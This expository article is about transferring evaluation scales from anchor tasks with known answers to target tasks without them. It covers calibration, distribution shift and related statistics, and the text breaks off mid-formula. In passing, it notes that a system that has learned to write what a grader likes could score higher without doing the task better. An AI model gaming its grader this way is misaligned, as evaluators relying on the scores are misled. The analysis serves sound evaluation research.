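# Transferring evaluation scales from tasks with known answers to tasks without them

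## What a score means when the answer is known, and when it is not

An evaluation scale defines what a score, such as 7 out of 10 or a probability of 0.8, means about the work that received it. People who evaluate language models usually build these scales on tasks with known answers, such as exam questions with a key or programs with tests, because they can check every score against the truth. They often then want to use the scale on tasks without known answers, such as open research questions or long reports. This step is called transfer, and it is hard to tell whether a score still means the same thing afterwards.

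In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) took this step with a model grader, a language model that marks other models' answers. They collected five models' answers to 500 questions sampled from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions that experts wrote along with the answers. The grader had to pass or fail each answer without seeing the answer key. Its best single-model version, a three-stage procedure running on OpenAI's o3, agreed with the key on about 82% of answers. They then ran a three-stage grader on models' answers to 500 questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. It again passed or failed each answer, but there was no key to check its decisions against.

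The o3 procedure agreed with the answer key on 82% of the examination answers. The published rates imply that only about 13% of those answers were correct, so a grader that failed every answer would have done better, agreeing with the key about 87% of the time. Of the answers that the o3 procedure passed, 31% were correct, and it failed roughly two thirds of the correct ones. Calculating these figures requires the key, so nobody can work out the corresponding figures for the unsolved questions from the verdicts alone.

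Ground truth is the correct answer or, more broadly, the true quality of a piece of work. Evaluators fit the scale on anchor tasks, where the ground truth is known, and then apply it to target tasks, whose ground truth is unknown. A grader is the person, model or procedure that gives the score.

### Why the truth is missing

Sometimes nobody knows the answer yet. The Stack Exchange questions had gone at least two years without a reply, and Nie and colleagues screened them to keep those with an objective answer. Each model's answer is therefore already right or wrong, and a later solution may show which it is.

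In other cases people could establish the truth, but doing so for every answer would take too much work. In First Proof, mathematicians set AI systems research problems that they have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers had 39 AI-written solutions to the second round's ten problems. They already had a complete human proof of every result, but they could not use those proofs as an answer key because a different argument may be equally valid, and on three problems the AI systems did find different arguments. So the organisers recruited about 30 specialists, obtained at least two reports on each solution, and sorted the solutions into four grades from essentially flawless to rejected. The reading was slow because, as the referees repeatedly noted, the solutions explained routine steps in great detail and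 hurried over the hard ones, or cited papers that do not contain the claimed result.

Experts also misjudge proofs. After the project's first round, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) withdrew the company's earlier view that its proof for problem 2 was likely correct. Referees disagree with one another too. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test set from the 39 refereed solutions by dropping one error-prone system and keeping only the solutions on which referees agreed, which left 16. Each system had submitted nine or ten solutions, so disagreement removed nearly half of the solutions left after that system was dropped.

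The remaining possibility is that there is no agreed standard. Two competent readers may differ over a short story with every fact about it in front of them. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, separates this case from missing information with a formula. Let R* be the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves. Then

1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

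where δ_r is uncertainty that further information would remove, and δ_u is uncertainty that no information removes, because the right output depends on the reader or on taste. Arithmetic and formal proofs have neither. A medical diagnosis has only δ_r, since more tests can help. Creative writing and open-ended advice have δ_u. As an illustration Majumdar points to writing benchmarks, where the best models bunch together well below the maximum score, while on mathematics benchmarks they bunch near the top. That fits a ceiling set by taste, though a noisy grader could flatten the scores in the same way. The formula also leaves out cost: a research proof has δ_r = δ_u = 0 and may still need three referees.

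What a transferred score can mean depends on why the answer is missing. If the answer exists but is unknown, a probability of 0.8 is a definite claim that later evidence may test. If answers are expensive to establish, an evaluator can pay to establish them for a small sample of cases. If there is no standard of correctness, "probably correct" means nothing until somebody supplies one, such as "a majority of these five editors would publish it", and the score is then a forecast of those editors' decisions.

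### From fully checkable to not checkable

Most tasks fall somewhere between those with a known answer, such as a sum, and those without one, such as a short story. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) separates tasks by how much time and money it takes to check an answer. Unit tests and mathematical solvers offer "cheap approximate verification", while human annotators and large model graders are slow and expensive.

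Official checkers have defects of their own, so their verdicts are only approximate. *Veritas* (2026) calls a checker reliable if it rejects wrong solutions and accepts correct ones, and holds that neither property can be established by reading its source code. The remedy is to run the checker on attempts independently known to be right or wrong. It must accept a reference solution and reject both an attempt that does nothing and a near miss, such as the reference solution with one step removed.

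Proposed answers to unsolved questions can sometimes be checked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems contains only questions for which a program can test a proposed answer. One asks for a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular symmetry. No known technique finds such a polynomial, but a computer can quickly tell whether a given candidate qualifies. Other problems in the collection are only partly checkable, because they ask for a method that works for all positive integers and the program tries it on a selected set of large ones. Passing that test is strong evidence that the method works, but not proof. Epoch AI also warns that requiring a program to do the checking biases the collection towards concrete problems and away from theory building.

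Results in a single release can differ widely in how easily they can be checked. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 long-standing mathematical problems. Only 127 solutions came with code that guarantees their logical consistency, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). People must check the others by reading them, and many of the papers run to more than 100 pages. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts and reports that three have since been withdrawn, none of which had a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Three withdrawals so soon after publication are weak evidence of the final error rate, since few people can have read the rest.

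It is easy to mistake what a program can count in reports, essays and news articles for what it can verify. After reviewers raised this point, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) divided its automatic measures into executable checks and surface measures. Executable checks certify a stated property, such as whether the code compiles, the reference exists or the figures add up. Surface measures are statistics of the text, such as length or readability. Outside code, the measures the paper had called verifiable turned out to be surface measures. Even an executable check that confirms a report's citations exist doesn't establish whether its conclusion is sound.

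When answers cannot be checked automatically, evaluators use learned scoring models and model graders. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting scores as proxies for the intended objective, and names creative writing, open-ended questions and long chains of actions as the typical cases.

### Four kinds of score

**Pass or fail.** A pass is a claim that the work meets a criterion, so its meaning depends on how strict the grader made that criterion. First Proof's organisers passed a solution if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, which allows a few errors that an author could easily correct. Seven of the ten problems in the second round had at least one passing solution under that rule. The organisers changed the problems and the scoring rules for the third round, so *From Solvers to Research* (2026)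 advises against combining the two rounds into one success rate.

A grader can score an answer by giving the **probability that it is correct**, as a number between 0 and 1. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, obtained such numbers from thirteen model graders by asking for them. A score of 0.8 should mean that about 80% of the answers that receive it are correct. Afrin and Shihab stress that whether this holds depends on the population of tasks, not on the grader alone.

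**Rating from comparisons.** People or models choose the better of two answers, and a formula turns many of these choices into a rating for each competitor. Elo ratings, whose differences predict who wins, are the best-known example. The ratings are purely relative, so adding 100 points to every rating changes no prediction, and one answer still wins when both are wrong.

**Position on a latent scale.** A latent scale measures something nobody observes directly, such as ability, which an evaluator infers from many responses. The idea comes from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, where item response theory estimates a person's ability from answers to questions of differing difficulty. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating AI systems the same way, and cites an analysis in which three underlying factors explained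 much of the variation among 29 language models on 27 tasks. This is the most ambitious claim of the four, because a system's position on the scale should predict its performance on tasks that nobody has set yet. Wang and colleagues expect such predictions to work, but caution that tests made for people may not measure the same thing in a model. For example, reversing the order of questions, which people barely notice, can substantially change a model's responses.

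### Calibration and discrimination

A probability score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the answers are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. An example with ten answers and two graders shows the difference.

| Answers | According to the key | Score from grader A | Score from grader B |
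|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | correct | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 5 to 10 | incorrect | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Grader A ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, but its probabilities are badly wrong. It gives 0.8 to six answers that are all incorrect, so anyone who accepts answers with a score of at least 0.5 will accept all ten. Grader B gives every answer 0.4. This is an accurate probability for the group, since four of the ten are correct, but it doesn't help in choosing among them.

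Grader A is easy to fix with the answer key, either by moving the threshold to 0.85 or by replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.8 with 0. Nobody would know to put the threshold at 0.85 without the key, because even a perfect ranking doesn't show where it belongs.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *ChainUQ* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties count as half. Grader A's AUROC is 1 and grader B's is 0.5, the value for random ranking (*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, 2026). To measure calibration, evaluators often use the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the share correct, and average the gaps.

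Grader A is an extreme case of a pattern seen in real models. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families and found that their confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions well, but their expected calibration error was high.

Good calibration also has limits. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of typed decision models, reports AUROC values between 0.80 and 0.96. One system, Jev, made 6 errors among the 819 Portuguese answers to which it gave a confidence of 0.97 or more. That is fewer than the stated confidence allows for, but the score does not show which six answers were wrong. Jev's expected calibration error in one language was 0.020 overall and 0.077 in the worst category of request. Small categories inflate this measure, so part of the difference is probably noise, but an average over many tasks can hide a group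 for which the probabilities are inaccurate.

### Notation and order of work

These symbols are adapted from Afrin and Shihab. X is everything the grader receives, including the task and the answer. S is the score, which lies between 0 and 1 when it is a probability. Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. P_A is the distribution of (X, S, Y) on anchor tasks, and P_T is the distribution on target tasks. The evaluator sees S on both kinds of task but sees Y only on anchor tasks. On target tasks, Y exists but is unobserved if the truth is unknown or hard to obtain, and it is undefined if there is no standard of correctness.

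For either distribution D, the base rate π_D = P_D(Y = 1) is the share of correct answers, and η_D(s) = P_D(Y = 1 | S = s) is the share correct among answers with score s. Perfect calibration means η_D(s) = s at every score that occurs. The calibration error is the average distance from that ideal:

CE_D = E_D |η_D(S) − S|

For grader A, η(0.9) = 1 and η(0.8) = 0, so the error is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. For grader B, the error is 0.

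A calibration map g is a function, fitted on labelled cases, that turns a raw score S into a probability g(S). If g always rises with S, it doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays the same, as Afrin and Shihab prove. A grader that ranks answers as well on P_T as on P_A may therefore give either excellent or useless probabilities on P_T.

To transfer a scale, an evaluator first states what the score should mean on the target tasks, then chooses anchor tasks that suit that meaning. The evaluator next fits the scale, links it to other tests or graders, and tests whether its meaning holds. Expert labels can stand in for some of the missing answers, and the evaluator then validates the scale wherever some true answers are available. Finally, the evaluator identifies where the transfer fails and limits the claim accordingly.

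## State what the score must tell you and what must stay the same

An evaluator who wants to pick the most promising of ten proofs needs only the order of the scores to be right. To publish an error rate for five hundred proofs, the evaluator needs scores that match how often proofs are correct. Stronger claims require more to stay the same between the anchor tasks and the target tasks.

### Four claims, from weak to strong

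The weakest claim is a **ranking of answers**, in which a target answer with a higher score is more likely to be correct. This requires η_T(s), the share of target answers with score s that are correct, to rise with s. The scores themselves may be far off, as grader A's were.

A **ranking of systems** compares the average scores of two or more systems on the same target tasks. Let V_1 be the share of system 1's answers that are correct, and let b_1 be its average score minus V_1, which is the grader's bias towards that system. Define V_2 and b_2 in the same way for system 2. Then

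difference in average scores = (V_1 − V_2) + (b_1 − b_2)

If the biases are equal, they cancel and the order is right, however large they are. But suppose system 1 is correct 50% of the time and has an average score of 0.60, while system 2 is correct 45% of the time and has an average score of 0.70 because it writes longer answers. The grader then ranks the worse system first. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes this as a common failure, since model graders often reward long and elaborate responses whatever their quality. It can happen even when the grader correctly ranks the answers within each system.

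To state the **share correct in a set**, the evaluator needs the average score to equal the target base rate π_T. With a calibration map g, the condition is E_T[Y − g(S)] = 0, which Landesberg and Narayan call a mean residual of zero. Individual scores can be too high or too low, as long as the errors cancel on average.

The strongest claim is the **probability that one answer is correct**. If a score is calibrated on the anchor tasks, η_T(s) must equal η_A(s) at every score that occurs on the target tasks. No cancelling is possible here, so this claim implies the correct share for the whole set. The reverse doesn't hold, but an error in the share sets a minimum for the calibration error. Afrin and Shihab prove that

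CE_T ≥ |π_T − E_T[g(S)]|

because an average of distances is never smaller than the distance between the averages. If the scores average 0.7 and only 40% of the answers are correct, the calibration error is at least 0.3.

| Claim about the target tasks | What must stay the same |
|---|---|
| This answer is more likely to be correct than that one | Higher scores still go with a higher share correct |
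| System 1 gives more correct answers than system 2 | The grader's bias is about equal for the two systems |
| 40% of these answers are correct | The errors in the scores still average to zero |
| This answer has an 80% chance of being correct | Each score has the same share correct as on the anchor tasks |

The evaluator also has to name the group of answers that the claim covers. Suppose two systems each give the same number of answers that score 0.7, and 80% of these answers are correct for one system but only 60% for the other. Reading the score as a 70% chance of being correct is accurate for the combined group but not for either system alone. Anyone who compared the systems by these scores would see no difference between them.

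### The same grader at two base rates

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones on both anchor and target tasks. On the anchor tasks, 60 of every 100 answers are correct. The grader accepts 54 of those and 8 of the 40 incorrect ones, so 87% of accepted answers are correct (54 out of 62). On the target tasks, only 10 of every 100 answers are correct. The grader accepts 9 of those and 18 of the 90 incorrect ones, so 33% of accepted answers are correct (9 out of 27).

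The grader is exactly as good at telling correct from incorrect answers as it was before. Only the base rate has changed. If a is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, f is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts, and π is the base rate, then

P(correct | accepted) = aπ / (aπ + f(1 − π))

A base rate near 10% is realistic for hard questions, such as the examination questions that Nie and colleagues used.

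Probability scores change in the same way, and the rule is simplest in odds, the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being incorrect:

target odds = anchor odds × [π_T / (1 − π_T)] / [π_A / (1 − π_A)]

A calibrated score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. When the base rate falls from 60% to 10%, those odds shrink to about 0.3 to 1, a probability of 0.23. Every score's odds shrink by the same factor, so the answers keep their order but all the probabilities become wrong. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) note that a classifier cannot in general be calibrated on two samples whose base rates differ in this way.

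### Three ways the tasks can differ

In that example, the base rate changed but the way the grader scored correct and incorrect answers did not. Real target tasks can differ from anchor tasks in other ways, and each difference needs its own correction.

Under **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs changes but P(Y|X), the probability that an input of a given kind is correct, does not. Suppose a grader marks computer programs. In both the anchor and target sets, short programs are correct 90% of the time and long ones 50% of the time. But three quarters of the anchor programs are short, compared with one quarter of the target programs.

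Under **label shift**, the base rate changes but P(X|Y) does not. Correct answers look the same as before, and so do incorrect ones, but the proportions differ. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a medical example, in which diseases cause symptoms. During an outbreak more patients have the disease, but those who have it show the same symptoms as before. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the assumption as reasonable when the label causes the input, as it does here. The assumption is less safe for grading, because harder tasks may produce subtler mistakes as well as more of them, and the grader would then accept more than 20% of the incorrect answers.

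Under **conditional shift**, both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) change. This happens when the standard of correctness changes. Suppose an anchor solution counts as correct if its final number matches the key, but a target solution counts as correct only if a referee finds the whole argument sound. A solution with the right number and a faulty step is then correct in the anchor set and incorrect in the target set, so P(Y|X) changes. P(X|Y) also changes, because solutions with faulty steps are among the correct ones only in the anchor set.

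Authors use different names for these shifts. González and colleagues call a change in the relationship between inputs and labels "concept shift", and list "target shift", "prior shift" and "global drift" among the names others use for label shift. Checking which conditional distribution an author holds fixed is safer than relying on the name.

### Reweighting the anchor tasks

Covariate shift can make a calibrated score miscalibrated even though P(Y|X) stays fixed. Suppose the grader gives every program a score of 0.8. This score is calibrated on the anchor tasks, where the share correct is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. On the target tasks, the share correct is only 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, because the score combines short and long programs and their proportions have changed. A grader that gave 0.9 to short programs and 0.5 to long ones would still be calibrated on the target tasks.

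Importance weighting corrects for the new mix by counting each anchor case in proportion to how common its kind is among the targets. The weight is

w(x) = P_T(x) / P_A(x)

Short programs get a weight of 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3 and long ones a weight of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The weighted share correct on the anchor tasks is 0.75 × 1/3 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is the target value. The evaluator needs no target labels for this calculation.

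Afrin and Shihab state the general identity. For any calibration map g and any loss ℓ, meaning a penalty for giving the probability g(S) when the outcome is Y,

E_T[ℓ(g(S), Y)] = E_A[w(X) ℓ(g(S), Y)]

To see why, group the cases by their input x. Within a group, the average loss is the same on both sets because P(Y|X) is the same and x determines the score. The target loss is the sum of these group averages, each multiplied by P_T(x). Writing P_T(x) as w(x) P_A(x) turns that sum into the weighted anchor loss. So among the maps the evaluator is considering, the one with the lowest weighted loss on the anchor tasks also has the lowest loss on the target tasks. If the grader gives different scores on repeated runs, X must include its random seed.

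The identity holds only if every kind of input found among the targets also occurs among the anchors, a condition called overlap. If some target programs run an entire website and no anchor program resembles them, then P_A(x) = 0, the weight is undefined, and the anchor tasks contain no information about those programs.

Weak overlap also reduces precision. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. If the weights average 1, the effective sample size as a fraction of the real sample is 1 divided by the average squared weight. With weights of 1/3 and 3 it is about 43%, so 1,000 anchor programs give the precision of about 430. Landesberg and Narayan warn against trusting this figure alone. In their experiment, they stabilised the weights until the effective sample size exceeded 80%, but estimates for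 new systems from one system's old responses still ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time. The old responses rarely resembled what the new systems would typically write.

Choosing how much of the input to include in X involves a trade-off. If X is the complete question and answer, and correctness is a matter of fact, then P(Y|X) is always 0 or 1 and cannot change. *Dive into Deep Learning* makes this point about any label that the input fully determines. But hardly any target text also appears among the anchors, so overlap fails. Evaluators therefore describe inputs by coarser features such as length, topic or difficulty. Those features can overlap, but evaluators must then assume that answers with the same features are correct equally often in both sets.

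*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports theorems about training a classifier on labelled data from one source to work on unlabelled data from another. Covariate shift doesn't guarantee success, even when either the inputs from the two sources are hard to tell apart or some single rule is accurate on both. Meeting both of these further conditions is enough, but an evaluator without target labels can't check whether such a rule exists.

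### One set of data, two answers

The corrections for covariate shift and label shift differ in what the evaluator is assumed to know. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) emphasises that this includes the distribution of target inputs under covariate shift, but not the distribution of target labels under label shift. Under label shift, the evaluator therefore has to estimate the target base rate.

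Lipton and colleagues estimate it from the classifier's own decisions. In the grading example, the share of target answers that the grader accepts is 0.9π_T + 0.2(1 − π_T). If the evaluator sees it accept 27%, then

π_T = (0.27 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.1

The method works for biased and uncalibrated graders as long as they accept correct and incorrect answers at different rates. If the rates were equal, the denominator would be zero. Simply reporting that 27% of the answers are correct, which González and colleagues call "classify and count", would overstate the true share almost threefold.

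The estimate of 10% depends on assuming label shift. Suppose the evaluator assumes instead that accepted and rejected answers are correct at the same rates as on the anchor tasks, 87% and 16%. The estimated share of correct answers on the target tasks is then 0.27 × 0.87 + 0.73 × 0.16, or about 35%. Both estimates use the same grader, anchor labels and 27% acceptance rate, so the difference comes from the assumption alone.

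Small departures from label shift also matter. If the grader accepts 25% of incorrect target answers rather than 20%, an acceptance rate of 27% implies a base rate of only 3%, and an accepted answer is correct about 10% of the time instead of 33%. An acceptance rate below 20% or above 90% on a large target set would contradict the label-shift assumption, but any rate in between is compatible with it.

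Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, show that the problem is general. In their example, inputs from two classes follow two bell curves, and the target inputs mix the same curves in different proportions. An evaluator who assumes covariate shift weights each case by how common its input is in the target set, while one who assumes label shift weights it by how common its class is. The labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs fit both assumptions equally well, but the two assumptions give different error rates for every possible classifier. Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, its target accuracy can be determined only if the assumptions and available data fix a single P_T(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input in the target set.

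Estimates made without target labels can still be accurate. Garg and colleagues also propose a method that sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those cases. It then uses the share of target cases above the threshold as the estimate of accuracy on the target. On a range of image and language datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but Garg and colleagues state that it must fail under some kinds of shift. González and colleagues tested methods for estimating base rates and found that many methods that handle label shift do not handle other shifts, and that no existing method handles all the shifts they simulated.

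### Two impossibility results

Comparing the share of correct answers on the two sets, which Afrin and Shihab call accuracy, is not enough to check a transferred score. They prove that when accuracy is equal, the target calibration error can be 0 or 1/2. The proof needs only two scores, 0.25 and 0.75, each given to half the answers. In the table, each set has 80 answers.

| Set | Correct among the 40 scored 0.25 | Correct among the 40 scored 0.75 | Share correct overall | Calibration error |
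|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 10 | 30 | 50% | 0 |
| Target, unchanged | 10 | 30 | 50% | 0 |
| Target, reversed | 30 | 10 | 50% | 1/2 |
| Target, sharper | 0 | 40 | 50% | 1/4 |

On the anchor tasks, 10 of the 40 answers scored 0.25 are correct, as are 30 of the 40 scored 0.75, so the scores exactly match the share of correct answers. The same is true in the unchanged target set. In the reversed set, 75% of the answers scored 0.25 are correct, but only 25% of those scored 0.75 are. Every score there is off by 0.5, even though the distribution of scores is the same in every set and half of the answers in each set are correct.

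A grader's probabilities can be wrong even without a complete reversal, which may be unlikely if scores usually keep some relation to correctness. In the sharper set, which is not part of Afrin and Shihab's proof, the grader separates correct from incorrect answers perfectly, better than it did on the anchor tasks, but its probabilities are still wrong by 1/4. Equal accuracy and a good ranking together therefore don't establish calibration. In their audit of real model graders, Afrin and Shihab also found the difference in accuracy to be only a weak warning sign.

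The second result is that, without an assumption about P_T(Y|X,S), no procedure using labelled anchor data and unlabelled target data can guarantee a target calibration error below 1/4. Afrin and Shihab prove this as follows.

1. Suppose every target case has the same input and the same score.
2. In one possible world, each target answer has a 1/4 chance of being correct. In another world, the chance is 3/4.
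3. The anchor data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both worlds, so the procedure returns the same probability q in both.
4. Its error is |q − 1/4| in one world and |q − 3/4| in the other. The two values are 1/2 apart, so q is at least 1/4 away from one of them.

Choosing q = 1/2 gives an error of exactly 1/4 in both worlds, and any other choice does worse in one of them. Collecting more unlabelled answers changes nothing, because they look the same in both worlds. Picking q at random doesn't help either, since the two errors always add up to at least 1/2.

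The 1/4 comes from the two worlds chosen for the proof. If the answers are always wrong in one world and always right in the other, the same steps give a minimum of 1/2. The minimum can't be higher than that, because someone who always estimates 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2. The result rules out a guarantee of small error, but it doesn't predict a large error on any particular set of tasks.

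The result no longer applies if the evaluator makes an assumption about the target tasks or gets evidence from them. The assumption need not hold exactly. If the share of correct answers at every score differs by at most 0.05 between the anchor and target tasks, a map that is perfectly calibrated on the anchor tasks has a calibration error of at most 0.05 on the target tasks. Every method that uses no target labels relies on some such assumption. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists several. Some methods require the target base rate, one assumes that it is close to the original base rate, and another assumes that the classifier is calibrated on the unlabelled cases.

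Checking even a few target answers can help a lot. If the two worlds in the proof are the only possibilities, an evaluator who checks eleven randomly chosen target answers and goes with the majority will identify the right world about 97% of the time. Real tasks allow many more possibilities and need more labels, but the labels provide information that unlabelled answers cannot.

### How economists and statisticians justify the same step

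Economists face a similar problem when a policy's main effect takes years to appear. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) consider job training, where the outcome of interest may be employment nine years later. They combine short-term outcomes, called surrogates, to predict the long-term one. They build the prediction from people whose long-term outcomes are known, then apply it to participants in a new experiment. In grading, the score corresponds to the surrogate and correctness to the long-term outcome. The anchor tasks correspond to the people with known outcomes, and the system that wrote the answer corresponds to the treatment.

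The method needs three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, after adjusting for recorded background characteristics, treatment is unrelated to how people would have fared with or without it. Random assignment can ensure this. Surrogacy means that once the researcher knows the surrogates and background characteristics, knowing who was treated doesn't help predict the outcome. For a grader, this would mean that two answers with the same score and recorded features are equally likely to be correct, whichever system wrote them. Comparability means that the same surrogates and characteristics go with the same distribution of outcomes in both groups. It also includes an overlap condition.

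Athey and colleagues use online advertisements to show how surrogacy can fail. If past advertisements were informative, clicks predict purchases, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. Similarly, a system that has learned to write what a grader likes could score higher without doing the task better. Adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the seller's website, is likely to reduce the bias, but it doesn't guarantee that surrogacy holds. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) describes another limitation, which arises when unobserved factors confound the relationships the method relies on.

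Athey and colleagues prove that their main assumptions together have no testable implications in the data the method uses, which parallels Afrin and Shihab's second result. They therefore looked for evidence in a Californian job training experiment that had recorded nine years of outcomes at four sites. They set aside the long-term outcomes at one site, Riverside, and used data from the other three to predict the programme's long-term effect there. Six quarters of short-term outcomes were enough for a prediction close to the true effect. They propose building a library of surrogate indices that have passed such checks in several studies. Using one of these indices in a new study would still require judging that the study resembles the earlier ones.

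Landesberg and Narayan apply the surrogate index to model graders and add a check with target labels. They fit a calibration map on one system's responses, then measure the mean residual on a small labelled sample from each other system. The map carried over to three systems but failed on a deliberately unhelpful one, whose true ratings averaged 0.31 below the predicted ones. The "true" ratings came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that the check can detect disagreement between two models, which may differ from disagreement with people. The check also supports only claims about averages. The reversed target set in the table above would pass because its mean residual is exactly zero.

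The choice of correction can also depend on why two populations differ. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) study transportability, or when researchers may apply an effect measured in one population to another. Suppose a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and New York's population is older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the researcher can average the Los Angeles effects weighted by New York's age distribution, the same reweighting as in the example of short and long programs.

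Now suppose the researcher has data on language proficiency but not age. Proficiency varies with age but doesn't influence the treatment or the outcome, and it differs between the cities. If the age distributions match and New Yorkers simply acquire language skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment. If proficiency differs because the populations differ in age, the result may need reweighting. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the recorded data can be identical in the two cases, so the researcher must know why proficiency differs to decide whether to reweight. The same problem arises in grading when answer lengths differ. Target answers may be longer because the problems are harder, which calls for reweighting, or because the system is wordy, which may have no bearing on correctness.

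Pearl and Bareinboim ask researchers to draw a diagram of causes and effects and to mark every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. If researchers leave a variable unmarked, they assume its mechanism is the same in both. For a transferred score, an evaluator might mark the mix of topics and the length of answers, and leave the standard of correctness unmarked. If that standard might differ too, reweighting the inputs cannot correct the score, and the evaluator needs labels from the target tasks.

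## Choose the tasks with known answers

An evaluator can't confirm from unlabelled target answers that scores mean the same thing on the target tasks as on the anchor tasks, but can choose anchors that make this more plausible. The conditions for reweighting and for the label-shift correction are more likely to hold when the anchors resemble the targets in subject, answer format, difficulty and the kinds of error in the answers.

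### What the two sets should have in common

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) suggests starting from the target question to find anchors on the right subject. The analyst describes an experiment or measurement that would answer the question but is impractical to carry out. This description often points to similar measurements that have been made but not published. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, experts forecast food prices under several Brexit scenarios, and the facilitator based the anchor questions on past changes in food prices. Unpublished answers are best because an expert might remember a published answer instead of estimating it, and a model may recognise a task from its training data.

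Answer format matters because a grader can often reject a wrong multiple-choice answer because another option fits better, which it can't do with an open-ended answer. Nie and colleagues therefore removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam before using it as a stand-in for their unsolved questions, none of which is multiple-choice.

Difficulty is harder to match, since two equally difficult tasks can be difficult for different reasons. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics that rate a question's demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field, on scales that start at 0 for no demand. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. If a system's abilities on four of these scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, it should fail a question whose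 demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds its ability. An evaluator can use the same rubrics to compare the demands of anchor and target questions.

One of the rubrics measures volume. A task that asks for ten simple additions and counts only a perfect set as correct is harder than a single addition, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. A system that gets each sum right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get all ten right about 60% of the time. Such tasks would be poor anchors for a hard proof, even if systems failed at both equally often.

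The kinds of errors can also differ between tasks with known answers and tasks without them. If the wrong anchor answers contain arithmetic errors, the evaluator learns how often the grader misses arithmetic errors. The referees in First Proof complained of hurried treatment of the hard steps and of citations to papers that do not contain the claimed result. A grader could catch every arithmetic error and still miss these faults.

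### Enough correct and incorrect answers

Suppose 95 of 100 anchor answers are correct, and the grader accepts one of the five incorrect ones. The estimated acceptance rate for incorrect answers is 20%, but with only five cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. If 10% of target answers are correct and the grader accepts 90% of correct answers, the share of accepted target answers that are correct could be anywhere from 12% to 95%. If the grader instead accepts ten of 50 incorrect anchor answers, the interval narrows to between 10% and 34%, and the share of accepted target answers that are correct is between about 23% and 50%.

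The anchors need not have the same base rate as the targets, because the label-shift formula takes the target base rate as a separate input. An evaluator with too few incorrect answers can collect more from harder tasks or weaker systems. But weaker systems may make mistakes that are easier to spot, which would make the grader look stricter than it is on the targets.

### Cooke's classical model

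People who consult experts faced the same problem long before language models. In 1988, Roger Cooke and two co-authors proposed scoring experts on questions with known answers before relying on them for questions without known answers. The resulting procedure is called the classical model. Cooke and colleagues list applications including nuclear safety, food-borne disease, the future of ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

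The anchor tasks in this method are called seed questions. The analyst knows the answers or will learn them, but the experts don't know them. For each question, an expert usually gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the true value. These divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scores. The calibration score is

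C = P(χ² ≥ 2N Σ_k s_k ln(s_k / p_k))

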